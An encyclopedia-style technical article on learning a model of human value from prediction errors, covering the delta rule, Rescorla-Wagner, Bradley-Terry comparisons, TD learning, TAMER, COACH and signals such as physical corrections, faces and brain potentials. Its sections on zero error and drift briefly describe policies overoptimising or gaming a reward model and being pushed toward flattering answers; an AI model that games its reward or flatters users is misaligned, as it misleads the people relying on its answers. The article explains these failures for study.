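# Training a model of human value from its prediction errors

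## How an error corrects a model of human value (ideas from 1952 to 1988)

Training a model of human value from its prediction errors is a machine learning method for teaching a computer system what people like, approve of or think right. A model in the system predicts how much people will value something, such as a robot's movement or a written answer. A person then rates it or chooses between it and an alternative. The difference between the prediction and the person's response corrects the model, so that its next prediction for a similar case is closer to what people report. Developers of chat assistants rely on the method because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer.

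Between 1952 and 1988, statisticians, electrical engineers, psychologists and computer scientists worked out most of the arithmetic now used to correct a model of human value. They usually had other purposes, such as sorting patterns of switches or explaining how an animal learns that food follows a light.

### The two loops

Learning runs in a loop of four steps.

1. The model receives a description of an item and outputs a number, its prediction of how people will value the item.
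2. A person responds to the item, and the system records the response as a number.
3. The system subtracts the prediction from the recorded response.
4. The system changes the model's internal settings a little, in the direction that would have made the difference smaller.

A *value-like quantity* is anything that stands for how good people find something, whether a rating, a preference, an approval or a moral verdict. We call it "value-like" because, in every application, it is an open question how well a response such as four stars out of five tracks what the person cares about. The *predictor* is the learned model that estimates this quantity. The *reference* is the measured human response, and the *prediction error* is the reference minus the prediction, so a positive error means that people valued the item more than the predictor estimated.

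A predictor on its own has no effect on anything. It gets one when developers attach a second loop, in which a *policy*, the system whose behaviour they want to shape, produces an item such as an answer to a question. The predictor scores the item, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring items become more likely. A predictor in this role goes by the name *reward model*. If $\hat r(x)$ is the predicted value of item $x$, the training searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average prediction over the items it produces:

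$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\,[\hat r(x)]$$

People affect the second loop only through the predictor, because that expression does not include them directly. Any mistake in the predictor becomes part of the policy's goal.

The first loop moves predictions towards the human responses, and the second searches for items with high predictions. The second can go too far, so that the predicted value rises while the true value falls (*overoptimisation*). The loops can run one after the other or at the same time. A *frozen* predictor gets no new human labels while the policy trains, whereas an *online* predictor does, usually on items that the current policy produces. This difference matters because the items that the predictor has to score change as the policy trains.

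### The delta rule

The simplest predictor describes each item by a list of numbers, its *features*, and attaches a weight to each. For a written answer one feature might count the correct facts and another the helpful examples. The prediction is the weighted sum $\hat r = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots$, and learning consists of finding good weights. After each human response $r$, every weight changes by

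$$\Delta w_i = \alpha\,(r - \hat r)\,x_i$$

where $\alpha$, the learning rate, is a small positive number. This is the delta rule, also known as the Widrow-Hoff rule or the least-mean-squares (LMS) algorithm. The factor $x_i$ shares out the correction. A feature with the value zero added nothing to this prediction, and its weight stays where it was; a feature with a large value added a lot, and its weight moves a lot. The rule comes from elementary calculus. Take half the squared error, $\tfrac12(r-\hat r)^2$, as the measure of how bad a prediction was. Its slope with respect to $w_i$ is $-(r-\hat r)x_i$, and a small step down that slope is the delta rule.

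Suppose an answer has the features (1, 2) and the weights are (0.3, 0.1). The prediction is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. A person rates the answer 1.0, so the error is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 and the second by 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.10. The new weights (0.35, 0.20) give a prediction of 0.35 + 0.40 = 0.75.

One update has halved the error. A second rating of 1.0 for the same answer would bring the prediction to 0.875, and each further one would halve the remaining error. The fraction of the error that an update removes is the learning rate times the sum of the squared features, here 0.1 × (1 + 4) = 0.5. At a learning rate of 0.2 the fraction is 1, so a single update removes the whole error. Above 0.4, each update overshoots the rating by more than the previous error, and the predictions swing more and more widely.

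In *Adaptive Switching Circuits* (1960), Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff of Stanford removed the whole error at every step, by hand. Their machine, Adaline (for "adaptive linear"), was about the size of a lunch pail and sorted crude geometric patterns into categories. The operator entered a pattern on a 4 × 4 array of toggle switches, each of which sent a signal of +1 or −1, and set the desired output with a separate reference switch. A meter showed the error as a voltage. The machine had 17 adjustable gains, one for each pattern switch and one for a constant level. The operator turned all 17 by the same amount, each in the direction that reduced the error, so each removed a seventeenth of it and the output then matched the desired one exactly. Every input was +1 or −1, so the squared inputs sum to 17, and the procedure is the delta rule with a learning rate of 1/17.

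Because all patterns share the same gains, adjusting the gains for the next pattern changed the result for the first. If the operator entered the first pattern again, its error would be small but not necessarily zero, so he went through the set repeatedly. Widrow and Hoff remarked that this routine "requires no thought on the part of the operator". In one run they used six patterns shaped like the letters T, G and F, with targets of +60 on the meter dial for each T, 0 for each G and −60 for each F. After each adjustment they read all six without adjusting anything and summed the squared errors to get a learning curve.

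They also worked out that an adaptive system ends up with noisy settings if it reacts strongly to a small sample, and with more precise ones if it adapts slowly. They measured this effect as "misadjustment", which compares the extra errors of a system that has seen few patterns with the errors of one that has seen arbitrarily many. From it they drew a rule of thumb that training needs several times as many patterns as there are bits in each pattern. The problem is worse with human ratings, since the same person may give an answer 0.9 today and 0.7 tomorrow. A learning rate that corrects each error in full fits the weights to the person's mood that day, while a lower rate averages over many moods but needs many more ratings.

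The error can also correct a model that is not a weighted sum. Sutton (1988) points out in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* that backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks with many layers, multiplies the error by a gradient. The gradient lists how much the prediction would change in response to a small change in each weight. For a weighted sum, the gradient is the list of features. A network's gradient takes more work to compute, but it is multiplied by the same error.

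From the beginning, Adaline's reference was the output a person wanted. That output was a category, and the operator knew for certain which letter he had entered. A person who rates how good an answer is cannot be as certain of the rating, but the delta rule treats both kinds of reference alike.

### The same rule in animal learning

In 1972 the Yale psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a theory of classical conditioning, the process by which an animal learns that a cue such as a light announces an event such as food. Each cue has an associative strength $v$, and the animal's expectation of food is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. Navarro, in *RW1972*, writes the theory with a number $x_k$ for each cue, 1 when the cue is present and 0 when it is absent. After a trial the strength of a cue that was present changes by

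$$\Delta v_i = \alpha_i\,\beta\,\Big(\lambda - \sum_k x_k v_k\Big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the greatest strength that the food can support (zero on trials without food), $\alpha_i$ reflects how noticeable the cue is, and $\beta$ is a rate that belongs to the food. The bracketed term is what happened minus what the animal expected. Replacing $\lambda$ with a human rating, the cues with features, and the two constants with a single learning rate gives the delta rule again. The abstract of *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning* credits Widrow and Hoff as the first to propose that rule.

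Earlier theories in psychology computed the change in a cue's strength from that cue's strength alone. Rescorla and Wagner instead subtracted the summed prediction of all the cues, which accounts for blocking, an effect that the psychologist Leon Kamin had made famous. An experimenter pairs a light with food until the light's strength reaches 1, equal to $\lambda$. He then presents the light and a tone together, again followed by food. The summed prediction is already 1 + 0 = 1, so the error is zero and the tone gains no strength, even though food follows it every time. When the tone later sounds alone, the animal does not salivate.

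Blocking can also occur in a model of human value. If the long answers in the first batch of ratings were also the good ones, the weight on length may grow until it predicts the ratings exactly. A feature for accuracy that is added later, and that always occurs together with length, will then gain no weight, even if accuracy was what the raters cared about. In that case the model predicts every rating correctly from the wrong feature, and the mistake doesn't show until the model has to rate a long answer full of errors.

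The theory has well-known failures as an account of animal learning. For example, an extinguished response partly returns after a rest, and an animal that has often met a cue without consequences is slower to learn about it later. The theory keeps only one number per cue, which cannot represent that history. It still spread to other fields. *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) surveys its use in research on human category learning, judgements of correlation and social psychology, among other areas. According to the review *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, equivalence to the theory became a benchmark for connectionist models (early neural networks), which often achieved it by building in the delta rule. All this work concerns people and animals as learners. When a reward model is trained, a machine learns from a reference that a person supplies,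 so the theory's success in psychology is no evidence that human ratings are a good reference.

### Learning from comparisons

Ratings are hard to compare between people, because one person's 7 out of 10 is another's 5. Many people who struggle to rate an answer can also say at once which of two they prefer. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented a model for such choices in 1952; the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s as a way to rank tournament players. Each item has a positive strength $p$, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is A's share of their combined strength, $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. An item three times as strong as its rival is therefore preferred in three comparisons out of four.

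It is more convenient to write each strength as $p = e^{s}$, where the score $s$ can be any number. The probability then becomes

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

and depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73% and a lead of 2 about 88%. Chess ratings on the Elo system use the same formula on a different scale.

The reference is now a label $y$, equal to 1 if the person chose A and 0 if the person chose B. As a measure of how badly the model did, statisticians take the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the actual choice: $-\log P$ for A, $-\log(1-P)$ for B. This loss is about 0.01 when the model gave the actual choice a 99% chance and about 4.6 when it gave it 1%. The slope of the loss with respect to $s_A$ is $-(1-P)$ if the person chose A and $P$ if the person chose B. One expression covers both cases, $-(y-P)$,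 and the slope with respect to $s_B$ is the same with the sign reversed. A downhill step of size $\eta$ is therefore

$$s_A \leftarrow s_A + \eta\,(y-P), \qquad s_B \leftarrow s_B - \eta\,(y-P)$$

The logarithms drop out, leaving the label minus the predicted probability, which is again a reference minus a prediction. When the scores are weighted sums of features, weight $i$ changes by $\eta\,(y-P)(x_{A,i}-x_{B,i})$. This is the delta rule applied to the difference between the two items' features instead of one item's features.

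If two answers have scores of 1.0 and 0.4, the difference of 0.6 gives the first a 65% chance of being preferred. The person picks the second, so $y=0$ and the error is −0.65. With a step of 0.5, the first score falls by 0.32 to about 0.68 and the second rises by 0.32 to about 0.72. The first answer's chance of being preferred is now 49%. An expected choice changes the scores less than a surprising one. If the person had picked the first answer, the error would have been 0.35 and each score would have moved by only 0.18.

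Every comparison leaves some error, because the label is 0 or 1 and the predicted probability lies strictly between them. The errors can still average to zero over many comparisons. If people choose A in 65 cases out of 100 and the model predicts 65%, the 65 errors of +0.35 cancel the 35 errors of −0.65. If people choose A every time, no finite gap between the scores fits perfectly, so the gap keeps growing, but more and more slowly.

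Unlike ratings, comparisons cannot show whether both answers were excellent or both useless, because adding 10 to every score leaves the probability of each choice unchanged. The model also places all items on a single line, so it cannot correctly represent a population that on the whole prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the predictor will settle on some compromise. The advantage is that scores learned from choices between A and B and between B and C also predict the choice between A and C, even if nobody has ever compared those two.

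### When the reference is the model's own later prediction

In all the cases so far, the reference comes from outside the predictor. Sutton was mainly interested in temporal-difference (TD) learning, in which the reference comes partly from the predictor itself. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program had used the idea, but Sutton was the first to treat it formally.

His example is a forecaster who estimates every day whether it will rain on Saturday. The delta rule has to wait for Saturday and then corrects each day's forecast against the weather. A TD method corrects each forecast against the next one. If Monday's forecast is 50% and Tuesday's is 75%, then the forecast for days like Monday goes up on Tuesday, before anyone knows about Saturday. In the simplest version, TD(0), the update reads

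$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(P_{t+1}-P_t)\,\nabla_w P_t$$

where $P_t$ is the forecast at time $t$ and $\nabla_w P_t$ is its gradient. The delta rule has the same form with the actual outcome $z$ in the place of $P_{t+1}$. The outcome enters TD(0) directly only at the last step, and it reaches the earlier forecasts gradually, over repeated weeks.

The two methods are closely related because the full error $z-P_t$ equals the sum of all the changes in the forecast from time $t$ to the end. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% from Tuesday onwards, and Saturday is wet, Monday's error of 50 points is the sum of a 25-point change on Tuesday and another on Saturday. A procedure that uses each change in full to correct all the earlier forecasts makes the same total weight changes over the week as the delta rule. Sutton calls this procedure TD(1) and proves the equivalence for linear predictors. The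 TD($\lambda$) family lies between the extremes, and in it the correction to a forecast made $k$ steps earlier is multiplied by $\lambda^k$ (this $\lambda$ is unrelated to Rescorla and Wagner's).

Sutton uses a board game to explain why a later prediction, which he calls "biased and potentially inaccurate", can be a better training target than the real outcome. Suppose long experience has shown that a certain position leads to a loss 90% of the time. A player reaches a new position that leads directly to the bad one, but then happens to win. Based on this game alone, the delta rule associates the new position fully with winning. TD learning rates it as another bad position, which is the better conclusion because the estimate for the known position summarizes many games, while the win is only one. The argument holds as long as that estimate is good. If it is wrong, TD learning passes the error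 back to every position that leads there, until enough real outcomes have corrected it.

TD learning has no advantage when a rating immediately shows whether a prediction was right, as it does for a finished answer. Sutton says that in such single-step problems it cannot be distinguished from the conventional approach. TD learning is usually used in the second loop. Many algorithms for training a policy maintain an estimate $V$ of the total reward still to come and correct it using $\hat r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$, where $\hat r_t$ is the reward model's output and $\gamma$ discounts later reward. Engineers also call this a prediction error, but it is the difference between two estimates and includes no human response. As it shrinks, the policy's estimates come to agree with the reward model, though they may still disagree with people.

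### Why zero error is not correctness

An error measured against real human responses has a limit of its own. The delta rule moves the prediction towards the average recorded response, and that average may differ from the value the response stands for. Write the recorded rating as

$$r = v + b + \text{noise}$$

where $v$ is what the item is worth and $b$ is the *measurement bias*, a systematic difference between the recorded response and the value. Noise cancels out over many ratings. Bias does not, because it points the same way every time.

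Suppose people always rate flattering answers 0.2 above their worth. The predictor has a feature that is 1 for flattering answers and 0 for others, and its other weights already predict the worth of every answer exactly. While the weight on flattery is below 0.2, flattering answers receive higher ratings than predicted, so the error is positive and the rule raises the weight. The weight settles at 0.2, where the error is zero but every prediction for a flattering answer is 0.2 above the answer's worth. A test on new ratings will not reveal this, because they contain the same 0.2 bias.

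In the second loop, the excess affects the policy's behaviour. If a plain answer is worth 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, the predictor scores them 0.7 and 0.8, so a policy that maximises the prediction gives the flattering one. The user gets 0.1 less than the best available policy would have provided, and this shortfall is the policy's *regret*. If people had rated every answer 0.2 too high, the order would have stayed the same and the policy would have chosen correctly, so a bias does harm here only where it differs between the options. Asking people to compare two answers cancels a bias common to both, but people still choose as though the flattering answer were worth more than it is.

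The ratings alone are not enough to tell whether the example contains any bias. If people rate flattering answers 0.2 higher, perhaps flattery is worth 0.2 to them, and "worth 0.6 with a bias of 0.2" predicts the same ratings as "worth 0.8 with no bias". Telling these apart requires another measurement, such as asking the same people again after they have acted on the advice. Even someone who holds that value simply is what people report has to say which report counts when the two disagree, and the delta rule uses whichever one the developers recorded. Averages can mislead even without bias. If half the raters give an answer 0.2 and the other half give it 0.8, the predictor settles at 0.5, where its average error is zero but its prediction is wrong for every rater.

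A predictor that has matched its ratings can still fail later, in three main ways. The reference can move, because people's preferences change or the system changes them, and the resulting gap between the old predictions and the new responses is one form of *drift*. A policy can *game* the predictor or the person by raising the predicted or recorded value without raising the underlying value. The predictor can also be wrong about cases unlike those it learned from. This difference between cases is called *distribution shift*, and a policy causes it on its own whenever training leads the policy to produce something new.

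## Ratings, corrections and bodily signals from live trainers (from 2008)

In 2008 W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin published TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). It lets a person train an *agent*, such as a game-playing program or a robot, by watching it act and pressing one button for approval and another for disapproval. Unlike Adaline's operator, a live trainer reacts a moment after each action, gives no feedback on many actions and may become stricter as the agent improves. Later researchers recorded pushes against a robot's arm, facial expressions, brain signals and the time people take to choose. Designers have to decide what each of these responses measures before they can interpret a model's errors in predicting it.

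### TAMER step by step

TAMER's predictor $\hat H(s,a)$ estimates how much the trainer will approve if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, where the state is whatever the agent can observe about its situation. Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, write the prediction as a weighted sum of features. In the original method the agent repeats a short cycle:

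1. The agent computes $\hat H$ for every action open to it and takes the one with the highest value.
2. The trainer watches and may press a button, worth +1 or −1.
3. A credit assigner divides the press among the recent actions that the trainer may have been reacting to.
4. The delta rule corrects the weights, with each action's share of the presses as the reference.

The third step deals with the trainer's reaction time. Approval that arrives now belongs to something the agent did earlier, and a fast agent has done several other things since. TAMER assumes a probability distribution $f$ for the delay. An action that began $t_2$ seconds before the press and ended $t_1$ seconds before it receives the credit

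$$c = \int_{t_1}^{t_2} f(t)\,dt$$

which is the probability that the press was a reaction to that action. Suppose the agent acts every 0.2 seconds and all delays between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds are equally likely. A press for approval gives nothing to the most recent action and a third of a point to each of the three before it. A second press 0.2 seconds later covers three actions again, shifted by one. The four actions now have labels of 0.33, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33. If the predictor gave the second of them 0.10, its error is 0.57. A single press cannot pick out one action, but over many repetitions the action that approval regularly follows collects more credit than its neighbours.

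TAMER chooses each action by the approval it predicts for that action alone, ignoring any approval that might come later. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent maximises the sum of all future rewards, which can easily go wrong when the rewards are human approval. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for every step towards a door and −0.5 for every step away from it. An agent that walks back and forth gains half a point per round trip indefinitely, while one that goes through the door collects only a few points before it finishes. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which such cycles produced unintended behaviour. TAMER avoids this cycle because it predicts more approval for a step towards the door than for a step away from it.

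In return, the trainer has to look ahead and immediately approve of a move whose benefit comes later. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, tested TAMER with simulated feedback on a 10 × 10 grid, and it did badly when the feedback was only the immediate reward for each move. Later versions of TAMER plan several steps ahead, so the trainer has to do less of this, but they can get stuck because trainers can only correct the predictor for situations the agent gets into. As Li and colleagues explain, an agent that never visits the states near the goal receives no approval for them, so it doesn't learn that they are worth visiting.

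### Deep TAMER's Bowling experiment

A weighted sum only works if a designer has chosen good features. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) wanted people to train an agent whose only input was the screen of the Atari game Bowling. Two successive images of 160 × 160 pixels contain 51,200 numbers, too many to learn about from the presses of a single session. So the researchers first trained a neural network on images from random play to compress each pair into 100 numbers from which a second network could reconstruct it. They then needed the trainers' feedback only to train a small network that predicted a rating for each of the four actions (do nothing, up, down and bowl) from those 100 numbers.

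They also changed the error. For a rating $h$ and a recent action with credit $c$, Deep TAMER reduces

$$c\,[\hat H(s,a)-h]^2$$

so it pulls the prediction for every recent action towards the full rating, and the credit only determines how hard it pulls. The system stored each press with the actions it might refer to, about 1,000 presses in a typical session, and kept learning from the stored ones while the trainer was silent.

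Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes, and then trained a fresh agent for 15 minutes. All nine agents scored at least as well as their trainers, and six scored better. On average, the agents overtook their trainers after 7 minutes, and after 15 they passed the average score of a professional game tester from an earlier study. The original TAMER, which uses a linear predictor, learned nothing useful from the same images. Two standard algorithms that learned from the game's own score also learned nothing useful, and in published results they still do poorly after 50 to 100 million steps.

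The result supports the main argument for learning from ratings, which is that people can judge a performance they could not produce. The support is limited, though, because two games are a small sample of a person's skill, particularly if they are that person's introduction to the game. Bowling is also easy to judge. Anyone can see how many pins have fallen, so a trainer's approval hardly differs from the score, and the experiment provides little evidence about values that nobody can count.

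Because the trainers waited for the pins, they usually pressed the button 2 to 4 seconds after the decisive throw or spin. The delay distribution that Knox and Stone had suggested has an average of about 0.6 seconds and gives less than 1% of the credit to anything more than 2 seconds old. Warnell and colleagues instead treated all delays from a fraction of a second up to 4 seconds as equally likely, which gives more than half of the credit to what happened 2 to 4 seconds earlier. In a small comparison, agents learned better with this uniform distribution. The trainers rated the right throws in both cases, but with Knox and Stone's distribution most of their approval was credited to whatever the agent did while the ball was rolling.

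### Trainers rate an action against the agent's current skill

TAMER learns a fixed function of state and action, so it works best if a trainer gives the same action in the same state the same rating every time. MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people rate this consistently. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, the worker moved a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and +50 (praise and treats), with "do nothing" at zero.

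The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two rounds, a "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog took a detour around them and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round all the dogs took the detour, so the first step was the same for everyone and only the dog's history differed.

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating of the same step in round three | Median |
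|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the step when the dog had been bad and scolded the same step in the other two groups. The "bad" group differed significantly from each of the others, which did not differ significantly from each other.

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that such ratings resemble the *advantage function* from reinforcement learning. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then continues with its present policy $\pi$, and let $V^\pi(s)$ be what it can expect if it follows that policy from the start. The advantage is the difference:

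$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose a state has three actions worth 1, 4 and 10. While the agent almost always takes the worst action, $V$ is about 1, so the middle action has an advantage of +3 and the trainer praises it. Once the agent almost always takes the best action, $V$ is about 10, so the middle action's advantage is −6 and the trainer scolds it. The best action's advantage has fallen from +9 to 0, because taking it is no better than what the agent already does. Animal trainers do much the same when they reward a rough attempt early on and withhold the reward for it later.

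The dogs' ratings do not fit this function exactly. Because an "alright" dog usually took the detour, the advantage of taking it again was about zero, yet these dogs received the lowest average rating. Perhaps their trainers were punishing them for not having improved. The study is good evidence that ratings depend on the agent's past behaviour, but weaker evidence for this particular formula.

### When praise fades

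Ratings of this kind cause problems for a predictor that treats each one as a target. For example, a trainer might rate an action 1 while the agent is learning it and 0 once the agent has mastered it. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a single feature equal to 1, each update after the ratings change removes a fifth of the error, so the prediction falls from 1 to 0.8, then to 0.64, and to about 0.11 after ten updates. If the predictor gives a worse action 0.3, the agent switches to that action after the sixth update, although the trainer only meant that nothing needed to change. This is a drift in the reference, because the rating changed while the trainer's opinion of the action stayed the same.

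Developers can prevent the simplest case by ignoring silence. In the pseudocode of the 2008 version, which Shah and colleagues reproduce, the weights change only when the feedback is not zero. That doesn't help when praise weakens without stopping. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to stay put whenever a ball was in view and to drive forward when only a cylinder was. To teach it to stay, they pressed the reward button many times in quick succession, and TAMER added the presses up to a large reward. When they then showed it both objects, it correctly stayed, and they rewarded it with a single press. The robot then drove forward, because one press was less than the predicted reward. The error was therefore negative, and the prediction for staying fell below the one for driving.

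Their own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), has no predictor of ratings. If the feedback $f$ is an advantage, the trainer has already compared the action with what the agent usually achieves, so COACH puts the human response in the place of the prediction error instead of the reference. The settings $\theta$ of the policy change by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s,a)$$

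where $\pi_\theta(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$, and the gradient points towards settings that make the action more likely. Praise therefore raises the probability of an action, however weak it is, and criticism lowers it. If a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and a trainer gives one of them +1, a learning rate of 0.2 raises its score by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1, which makes the first action 55% likely. Silence afterwards leaves it at 55%.

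With COACH, one of the paper's own authors taught the TurtleBot five behaviours in less than two minutes each, although the robot chose a new action every 33 milliseconds. TAMER learned the three simple ones and failed at the two that combined behaviours taught earlier. For one of these, the trainer first taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and then rewarded the whole approach at once. COACH can learn from such a reward because it keeps a fading record of past actions and applies each button press to the entire record. For the strongest reward, +4, an action's weight in the record takes almost four minutes to halve.

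Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, gave COACH a neural-network policy and trained it in the video game Minecraft. It learned to find a gold block and to patrol the edges of a room, from fewer than 100 feedback signals and within 10 to 15 minutes. The amount of feedback fell as the agent improved, as the theory predicts. In some trials of the patrol task, Deep TAMER forgot what it had learned and never recovered. Here too the trainers were two of the authors, so these experiments show what someone who knows the algorithm can achieve and are weaker evidence about ordinary users.

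COACH doesn't learn to predict ratings, so it produces a trained policy but nothing that could score new behaviour or train another agent. Like TAMER, it also depends on an assumption about feedback. Shah and colleagues consider a trainer who gives the immediate reward for each move. One path gives 10 at once, the other 4 followed by 10. Someone who counts a reward one step away at half its value prefers the first path, since 4 + 5 is less than 10. The original COACH does not discount later rewards, so it compares 14 with 10 and learns the second path. Their variant adds the discount, and they prove that it converges for immediate rewards, right-or-wrong labels and advantages, though for a complex policy it may reach only a local optimum. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, warn that the type of feedback can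 vary with the task, trainer and instructions, and that learning depends critically on whether it matches the type the algorithm assumes.

### Physical corrections and missing features

Someone who sees a robot arm carry a cup too high above a table can push the arm down. The push contains more information than a button press, because it shows which path the person would have preferred. Suppose the robot describes a path by features such as its average height and its distance from people, collected in a list $\phi$. A common rule changes the weights by

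$$\Delta w = \alpha\,[\phi(\text{corrected path}) - \phi(\text{planned path})]$$

If the person lowers the arm by 0.1 metres on average, the weight on height falls, and the robot plans lower paths afterwards. The rule resembles the update for comparisons, with the corrected path as the winner, but it has no factor that shrinks the update when the result was expected.

Now suppose the person pushes the arm sideways because the cup was passing over a laptop, but the robot has no feature for laptops. The push also happens to raise the arm by 0.1 metres and bring it 0.05 metres closer to the person. With a learning rate of 1, the weight on height rises by 0.1 and the weight on distance from people falls by 0.05. The robot has learned to carry cups high and near people, when the person wanted neither, and it may still carry a cup over the next laptop. More corrections of the same kind don't solve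 the problem, because they only change the weights on features the robot already has.

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) lets the robot learn the missing feature. When the robot's existing features explain a correction badly, it asks the person to guide the arm from a position where the missing feature is strongly present, such as directly above the laptop, to one where it is absent. A neural network learns a feature whose value falls along the way, and the robot adds it to its reward with a learned weight. In tests with a robot arm and in a simulated user study, the method needed less data than learning a whole new reward from demonstrations, and its results generalised better. It still relies on the robot detecting that its features are inadequate, which the coincidental changes in height and distance could hide in the laptop example.

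People also push clumsily, overshooting or disturbing one aspect of a movement while correcting another. *StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) treats the robot's estimate of the person's preferences as a point that moves with each correction and should settle at the true preferences. It uses stability theory to alter the learning rule so that the estimate settles there under a larger set of human inputs, including noisy and biased ones. In simulations and a user study, the robot's estimates were more accurate and its regret was lower than with earlier rules.

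### Faces, brain signals and response times

Trainers give feedback often at first and then less and less. In an earlier experiment, Knox and colleagues deliberately made an agent perform worse whenever its trainer gave less feedback. The trainers responded with more feedback, but the agents ended up performing worse. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), who recount this in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a signal that trainers could give without effort. At the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, they filmed 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 training a TAMER agent to play a version of Super Mario. Only the key presses trained the agents, but the researchers told some participants that their facial expressions would help too. They also showed some participants a leaderboard with the scores of their family or friends.

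Afterwards a neural network learned to classify each key press as positive or negative from the two seconds of video around it. For people who were not in its training data, its accuracy was 66% with neither the instruction nor the leaderboard, 70% with the instruction alone, 73% with the leaderboard alone and 78% with both, compared with about 50% for guessing. The instruction and the leaderboard both made people's faces more expressive, so the network was least accurate on the most natural expressions, which are the ones a system in everyday use would have to read.

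To test whether such readings could train an agent, the researchers replaced the recorded key presses with the network's guesses. In three of the four groups, the resulting agents were only a little better than agents trained on random feedback. In the group with 78% accuracy, they scored around 10 points, compared with about 20 for agents that received the correct sign of every press. These agents also had an easier task than a live system, because they used the trainer's face only at moments when the trainer had pressed a key, and at other times a person may smile for reasons unrelated to the agent.

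The scores were an imperfect measure of success. After a while, many trainers began to teach Mario things that earn no points, such as picking up mushrooms, and the scores fell. Some of this decline may have happened because Mario was learning what the trainers wanted.

Brain signals require even less effort from the trainer. When people notice a mistake, their own or someone else's, electrodes on the scalp can pick up an *error-related potential*. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, a review by Poole and Lee (2021), describes it as a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event and a positive one after 200 to 500 milliseconds. A detected potential typically becomes a reward of −1, and its absence can count as +1 or as no feedback. In one of the reviewed experiments, a robot arm learned from these potentials which of its actions belonged to which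 of a person's hand gestures, while the person only had to watch it make mistakes.

Detecting the signal is difficult. In one study in the review, detection was 67% accurate on average, and agents learned only slightly less well than from deliberate answers. In another, accuracy was 73%, and agents learned faster from the signal and the task's own reward together than from that reward alone. A third study found clear benefits for people whose signals could be classified with more than 65% accuracy. Results were mixed below that level and worst near 60%. A later method that estimated its own uncertainty and set doubtful labels aside made progress even at 55 to 60% accuracy.

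Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how useful a detector is. If an agent acts correctly 80% of the time, a detector that never reports an error is 80% accurate but gives the agent nothing to learn from. A detector that catches half of the mistakes and raises a false alarm for one correct action in ten is only slightly more accurate, at 82%. If each reported error counts as a reward of −1 and every other action as +1, correct actions receive an average reward of 0.8 and mistakes an average of 0, which is enough to tell them apart. However, this measurement bias would lead a predictor trained on these rewards to rate mistakes as neutral.

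Response times are the easiest of these signals to collect, because a computer can record them whenever somebody makes a choice. Psychologists often describe a choice as a process in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. This is the drift-diffusion model. If the evidence moves towards A at an average speed $u$, which stands for the strength of the preference, and the thresholds lie at a distance $a$ on either side, then with a standard amount of noise

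$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2au}}, \qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{a}{u}\tanh(au)$$

The first formula is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. With $a = 1$, a person with a preference of strength 2 chooses A 98.2% of the time, and one with a preference of strength 4 chooses it 99.97% of the time. In thirty choices, both would more likely than not pick A every time, which would make their choices identical. Their average times are 0.48 and 0.25, so the person with the weaker preference takes almost twice as long. If each choice of A counts as +1 and each choice of B as −1, the average choice divided by the average time is exactly $u/a$, which recovers the strength. By 2026, researchers were using response times to recover information missing from such binary choices.

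A slow answer can also come from a long text, a distraction or a cautious temperament. In the model, caution means a larger $a$, so $u/a$ can be the same for a cautious person with a strong preference and a hasty person with a weak one.

### Treating a response as evidence

In TAMER, a rating is a number that the predictor should learn to reproduce. Designers can instead ask which values would have led a person to respond in this way. For that they need a model of the human, $P(\text{response} \mid \theta)$, which gives the probability of each response for someone with the values $\theta$. Bayes' rule then turns a response into a revised estimate of the values:

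$$P(\theta \mid \text{response}) \propto P(\text{response} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

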